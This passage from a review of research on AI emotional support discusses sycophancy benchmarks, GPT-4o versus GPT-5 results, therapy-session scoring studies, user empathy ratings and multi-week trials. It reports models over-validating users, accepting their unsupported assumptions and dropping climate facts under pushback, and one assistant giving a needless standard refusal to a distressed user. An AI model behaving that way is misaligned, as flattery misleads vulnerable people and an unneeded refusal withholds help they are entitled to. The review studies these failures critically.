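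A high rate of validation isn't necessarily a fault. In one *ELEPHANT* example, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making friends. A Reddit user recommends a parent-and-baby group, while DeepSeek's model first tells her that her feelings are completely normal, which the benchmark counts as sycophantic. Many people would welcome that reply, and *ELEPHANT* itself describes affirmation as helpful in this case. The human validation rate of 22% comes from advice by Reddit users and other strangers, so it's a poor target for a supporter.

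The benchmark's validation score also doesn't separate accepting someone's emotions from accepting their point of view, the distinction that matters for Marta. In a related criticism, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) says that an earlier version of this work took its categories from theory, and that nobody had checked whether people experience them as separate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors can't solve the problem until researchers specify the boundary between support and sycophancy, because the same words can be good support in one context and harmful in another. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes a continuum along which appropriate support gradually becomes too much.

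The timing of disagreement also matters. When Marta admits that her husband thinks she is at work, a supporter could truthfully reply that she is deceiving him and that it will get harder to stop. She might well end the conversation before mentioning her father or deciding to tell her husband. A supporter who accepts her fear first and raises the deception two turns later may help her more, but a test that scores each reply separately would mark the accepting reply as sycophantic.

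A model can sometimes ask a question instead of agreeing with the seeker or correcting them. "How has he taken bad news before?" lets Marta test her prediction without telling her it's wrong. *ELEPHANT* recommends research into follow-up questions for this reason, but warns that asking for evidence every time would spoil the conversation. Models that use the same template of validation and advice for everyone seldom ask such questions.

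Prompts haven't solved this problem either. In ELEPHANT, models told to be less validating stopped validating even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't improve their judgement, and GPT-4o's validation of people seeking advice rose from 56 to 71 points above the human rate.

### Whether newer models agree less

OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with the stated aim of reducing sycophancy, and it improved on GPT-4o in some respects. The table uses ELEPHANT's results. "Accepting the framing" means answering without questioning the user's assumptions.

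| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Validating people who ask for advice, compared with the human rate | +56 points | +44 points |
| Validating posters whom Reddit judged at fault, compared with the human rate | +76 points | +45 points |
| Clearing both sides of a conflict | 40% | 22% |
| Accepting the framing of people who ask for advice, compared with the human rate | +34 points | +22 points |
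| Accepting the framing of posters judged at fault, compared with the human rate | +34 points | +41 points |
| Accepting the framing of statements with unsupported assumptions | 84% | 95% |

GPT-5 validated users less and was more consistent between the two sides of a conflict, but it accepted users' assumptions more often on most of the tests. This could matter a great deal in emotional support, where someone who writes "I think my partner doesn't care about me" may get calm, practical advice on coping with an uncaring partner without being asked what the partner did.

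GPT-5 is now several versions old, but newer models still endorse one-sided accounts at least some of the time. Trained raters in *What Users Cannot See* found this with GPT-5.6, though the replies weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Outside emotional support, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported in November on research by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users pushed back.

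## Live conversations with people

Someone reading a conversation can't tell whether it helped, and a simulated seeker has no life outside the conversation for it to affect. Several studies have instead had real people talk with a model. The models did the warm, general parts of support well but were less reliable at fitting it to the person, much as the simulations suggested. Unlike simulations, these studies also reflect the fact that people usually know or guess they are talking to a machine, and that many of them care.

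### Therapy sessions scored like a therapist's

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Researchers use the Cognitive Therapy Scale to judge how well a therapist delivers it. The maximum score is 66, and 40 counts as competent. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues used the scale to score a chatbot.

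The participants were 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as presentation anxiety or perfectionism. Students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder were excluded. Each participant had one 30-minute session, with 49 messages on average. A second model in the background tracked the time and the conversation, and cued the chatbot to move from building rapport to working out the problem, then to an intervention, and finally to the close. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts.

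In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) reports that the chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1. Human therapists in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3, so many of their sessions probably scored below 40 too.

How far the chatbot trailed depends on which human studies it is compared with. In the table, a negative difference means the chatbot scored lower.

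| Human studies | Number | Difference (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.30 | 0.020 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.08 | 0.506 |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.52 | < 0.001 |

The chatbot did about as well as therapists in the six best studies and better than them in the middling ones, so the therapists' overall lead must come from the remaining six. If every study counted equally, therapists would be about 1.2 standard deviations ahead in those six. These are presumably the weakest studies, so the overall lead is poor evidence that therapists are more skilled. But six good studies are also too few to establish that the chatbot is equally skilled.

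The chatbot scored higher than the therapists on general skills such as showing empathy, validating feelings and working with the client. It had trouble identifying the client's key beliefs, guiding the client to discover things for themselves, and adapting its techniques to the individual. The background model may have contributed to these problems, since it gave the chatbot the order of a session but apparently no way to tailor one.

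The raters knew they were scoring an AI and used a scale designed for video or audio recordings. Herbener also told PsyPost that new ways of assessing chatbots may have to account for sycophancy, because challenging a client's beliefs is often considered important for change. A chatbot could score well on warmth because it agrees too readily.

A larger study used the same kind of scale, and its results favoured AI more strongly. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes live sessions with 227 people. Each person talked to a general model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same kind of model with a therapy system built around it, or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing which group each came from. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists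 on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), the therapy system raised the models' scores by 43%, and 74.3% of sessions with it scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions.

Limbic makes the system, and the study included only six therapists, who had to work by typing. The comparison between AI systems is more useful here than the comparison with therapists. It suggests that a prompted general assistant and a purpose-built therapy system can perform very differently even when they use the same underlying model. However, Limbic set up both versions, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

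Progress since the first such comparisons is clear. Psychiatric News (2025) reported a test in which a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute session with a role-playing patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals scored the transcripts, and the psychiatrist did better in most areas.

### The cost of one poor reply

Only the person in a conversation knows how a reply felt, though trained raters can judge its technique. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 employees of a large technology company to spend about four weeks talking to an assistant whenever they wanted help. Of the 695 conversations, 30% concerned personal issues, and the rest concerned work problems or tasks such as writing.

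After each conversation, the participants rated the empathy of every reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They gave an overall rating and seven specific ones, for qualities such as understanding their feelings, responding appropriately and remembering what they had said. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant, which they did for more than half of the replies.

Conversations with at least one poor rating scored 0.66 points lower for overall empathy, after adjustment for the model, the topic and the person's characteristics. Without adjustment, the difference was 1.14 standard deviations. People aged 26 to 55 were also much less willing to use the assistant again after a poor reply.

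The average lengths of the conversations imply that about a quarter of them contained a poor reply. Yet only 20 of the 672 conversations that the researchers could anonymise had an *average* rating of poor or very poor. A supporter can therefore have an excellent average rating and still give poor replies fairly often.

The poor reply may not have caused the whole drop. Participants rated the replies only after the conversation ended, so someone who left annoyed may have rated a reply as poor because they were already annoyed. Conversations with a poor reply were also about two turns longer, and a longer conversation has more chances to include one.

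The participants' comments are easier to interpret. One person was worried about making progress on several projects and got seven suggestions. When they said the list was overwhelming, the assistant apologised and sent three more. Another, upset about their boss, complained that the assistant kept pushing one solution when they replied by describing their feelings. A third felt guilty about suing their sister and got a standard refusal, which they described as a cry for help met with "I can't help you".

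Small signs of attention could make participants feel heard. One participant, who was worried about a dog's behaviour, had mentioned cutting their walks short. When the assistant brought this up later, the participant wrote that it "made me feel heard".

The assistants ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so some of these failures, especially the standard refusal, may be out of date. Even then, prompting helped. Suh and colleagues gave one version of GPT-4 instructions based on their seven qualities, and participants rated it 0.35 points higher than plain GPT-4. However, the instructions named the same qualities that participants rated, which gave that version an advantage.

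The ratings are also hard for model judges to predict. GPT-4o read the conversations and predicted, on five levels, how empathic the users had found them. It was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for answering "very good" every time. Some of what the users wanted wasn't in the text. One participant marked replies down for not including videos but had never asked for any, so no reader of the transcript could have known.

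### Whether empathy wears off

Participants in one experiment felt closer to the model over time, even though they complained that its empathy seemed thinner as the conversation went on. The complaint is unsurprising, because models tend to repeat their tactics from turn to turn.

In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 82 young Koreans exchange personal disclosures with GPT-4o. Each participant worked through 33 questions, from light to very personal, in three stages of about 15 minutes each. GPT-4o also answered every question, playing a character whose personality was similar to the participant's, opposite to it, or neutral. After each stage, participants rated how close they felt to their partner on a seven-point scale.

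In the first study, 29 people received ordinary GPT-4o replies, and closeness rose at every stage. In interviews afterwards, however, they described the replies as formulaic. One said the model picked out keywords and responded with generic empathy, and that nearly every reply ended with "Shall we move on to the next question?"

The rise in closeness is weak evidence that the replies got better. The questions come from a procedure that psychologists developed to make strangers feel close, and telling someone increasingly personal things may have that effect even if the answers are dull. Nobody in the study went through the same questions with a person, so we can't tell how much closer they might have felt to a human partner.

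In the second study, with 53 other people, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it, to sound more natural and to sympathise only where this fitted the character. After the first stage, these participants felt closer to the model than those in the first study (2.87 against 2.26), but by the third stage the difference was no longer significant. Hong and colleagues conclude that the early advantage faded as agreement accumulated.

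That is plausible, but the advantage may not have shrunk at all. The estimate fell from 0.53 standard deviations to 0.22, and the confidence interval for the later estimate, −0.23 to 0.68, includes the original 0.53.

The interviews better support their explanation. Among participants whose partner had a similar personality, ten of 16 found the rewritten replies too positive or agreeable, compared with one of 13 in the first study. One participant called the model "almost too inhumanly positive". In the study by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, however, people who discussed a real conflict with an agreeable model liked its replies better than critical ones. Perhaps people like a model to take their side in a quarrel but find it grating when it agrees with everything they say.

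An automatic empathy score for single replies gave similar results for the 20 people who described hollow or excessive empathy in interviews and the nine who found the empathy well judged. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but testing one reply at a time would be expected to overlook this kind of failure.

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 live conversations with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to 59 with another crowd worker, all about news articles. Participants rated the chatbots as less empathetic than the people but rated the chatbot conversations higher for quality. Their quality ratings also depended about half as much on the partner's empathy when the partner was a chatbot.

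This is nearly the reverse of the result for written replies, where readers usually find the model more empathic. Unlike in those studies, the chatbots here had to keep to two sentences, the subject was the news instead of the participant's own trouble, and the word "Bot" appeared beside the chatbots' messages. The main question was whether the partner had "genuine empathy", which some people would deny to any machine, whatever it wrote. GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathic without being told which speakers were bots, so the label may not be the whole explanation. But its scores barely correlated with users' opinions of the chatbots (0.06), so they are weak evidence.

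Participants gave these ratings once, at the end, so the ratings can't show whether empathy faded along the way. Plotting SENSE-7's reply-by-reply ratings against turn number, separately for personal issues, would test this directly. The analysis would have to allow for the possibility that dissatisfied people leave early.

### Anger and fear

Some of the most favourable recent results come from studies described in the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support*. The studies used everyday situations, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Participants weren't told whether a person or a language model had written the messages they received. In situations that involved anger and fear, they found the models' messages more emotionally supportive than people's. The models mostly used the same strategies as people,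 and ChatGPT's were the most similar.

This result belongs more with the blinded ratings of written replies than with live conversation. Finding a message supportive, becoming less angry, and feeling lasting relief are also different outcomes.

An experiment described in the UCLA Anderson Review used live chats and measured anger directly. Participants wrote at least 80 words about something at work that had made them angry, rated their annoyance from 1 to 7, and then talked to a chatbot that had been given the details. Anger fell in every group, both among participants who believed they were chatting with a human expert called Emily Carter, whose profile included a photo, and among those who knew it was an AI.

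The fall in anger among people who knew they were talking to an AI is encouraging, because chatbot users normally know this. But everyone in the experiment talked to the same kind of bot. Anger often fades by itself, and writing about an incident may also help. A group that wrote the 80 words and then waited would show how much the conversation added. A group that talked to a real expert would show whether the bot did better or worse than a person.

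### The same words from a machine

Telling people that an AI wrote a reply makes it seem less empathic. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after receiving them.

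The effect held for short and long replies and across different delays and language models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised emotion. Participants also rated replies lower when they only suspected that AI had helped the supposed human write them. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparable pattern for therapy transcripts.

An AI wrote the responses in both conditions, so the quality of the wording can't explain the difference. People apparently value a sympathetic response more when they think someone chose to spend time understanding them.

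Tests that hide the source therefore show only which text people prefer when they don't know where it came from. That is the right way to judge the writing, but chatbot users know they are talking to a model, so the results apply less broadly than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that labeling a reply as a model's lowers its rating by 0.3 standard deviations. The models' average advantage in blinded tests would then shrink from 0.54 to 0.24, and the chance that a random model reply outscores a random human one would fall from 65% to about 57%.

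The label effect may be smaller among people who choose to seek support from AI. Experiments assign labels at random, including to people who dislike AI and would never confide in it, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT to talk about a divorce has already accepted the source. In the Manchester studies, many participants correctly guessed which messages came from AI, but where the models' messages had been rated as more supportive, guessing correctly didn't make them less helpful. Guessing may feel different from being told, though, so this result doesn't rule out the label effect.

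### Choosing a person anyway

People also tend to choose a human supporter, even though they rate AI support higher once they receive it. Euro Security's *Comforting words from AI are often better received* (2026) reports this finding from research by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Toronto.

The two findings are compatible because people choose before they read a reply and rate it afterwards. They may expect too little of the AI, in which case more of them should choose it again after trying it. Or they may want something that a rating of the reply doesn't capture, such as being known by another person.

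An experiment described in Nautilus' *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you* supports the second explanation for at least some people. After an emotional experience, 40% of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a human response when they could have had a chatbot's immediately. A reply that late would be of little use for coping with the original problem. Those who chose a human said they wanted someone who could truly understand them and care. The other 60% preferred the immediate reply.

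In blinded comparisons, people don't know whether support comes from a person or a model, and they can't choose between them. A model can win every comparison and still go unused by people who want to talk to a person, so a service that replaced its human supporters because of these ratings might lose those users. Their choice doesn't prove that human support works better, since that depends on what happens to people afterwards.

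### Results after several weeks

Relief right after a chat may not last. To test for lasting benefit, researchers have to follow people for weeks and compare them with others who got a different intervention or none.

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a purpose-built system developed at Dartmouth College. It was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). The trial involved adults with significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder. Therabot's users improved more than people on a waiting list, according to Cheng's summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026).

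The Therabot trial used a waiting list as its control, which accounts for symptoms easing naturally over time but not for the effects of expecting help or spending time on one's problems each day. The trial therefore supports Therabot as a whole, but it can't show how much Therabot's conversational skill contributed or whether a person would have helped more.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a closer comparison with people. Participants with social anxiety followed an internet-based CBT programme and received feedback from either an AI or a human. They expected to improve more with a human, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI as with a human.

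The AI had a limited role in that study because the programme supplied the treatment and the feedback accompanied it. Therapist-supported internet CBT was already known to work for social anxiety. A general assistant in an open conversation has to decide what the person needs, and models have the most trouble with that.

Evidence on ordinary chatbot use over weeks is less favourable, though it mostly concerns people's social lives rather than their symptoms. Fortune (2026) reports on an experiment from the research network CESifo that followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Participants thought their conversations with chatbots went better than they would have with a human, but using the chatbots may have left them lonelier.

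*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes a randomised trial of ChatGPT in which use was associated with less socialising and more dependence on the chatbot, especially among people who spent more time with it. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so seasonal changes in mood could explain some of its findings. The link with time spent is also ambiguous, because people who are already withdrawing from others may chat for longer. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) reports better mental health and weaker ties to other people. If both effects are real, a trial that measured only symptoms would miss the weaker ties.

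These studies differ in their participants and outcomes as well as their systems, so they don't show that purpose-built chatbots help people while general ones harm them. Showing that would require a trial that assigned similar people to one type of chatbot or the other for several weeks and measured both symptoms and loneliness. Without such a trial, Therabot's results are weak evidence about how asking a general assistant for support affects people.

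It is also unclear whether more empathy produces better long-term results. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared a standard chatbot for physical activity coaching with a more empathetic version over a longer period. It concludes that users benefit from added empathy even if they struggle to notice it. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 of the conversations using the prompt by Kumar and colleagues, the two versions' average empathy scores didn't differ significantly. The study also linked empathy scores to what users reported at their check-ins, but the reports could have influenced the scores, since a chatbot may respond more warmly to a user who reports doing well.
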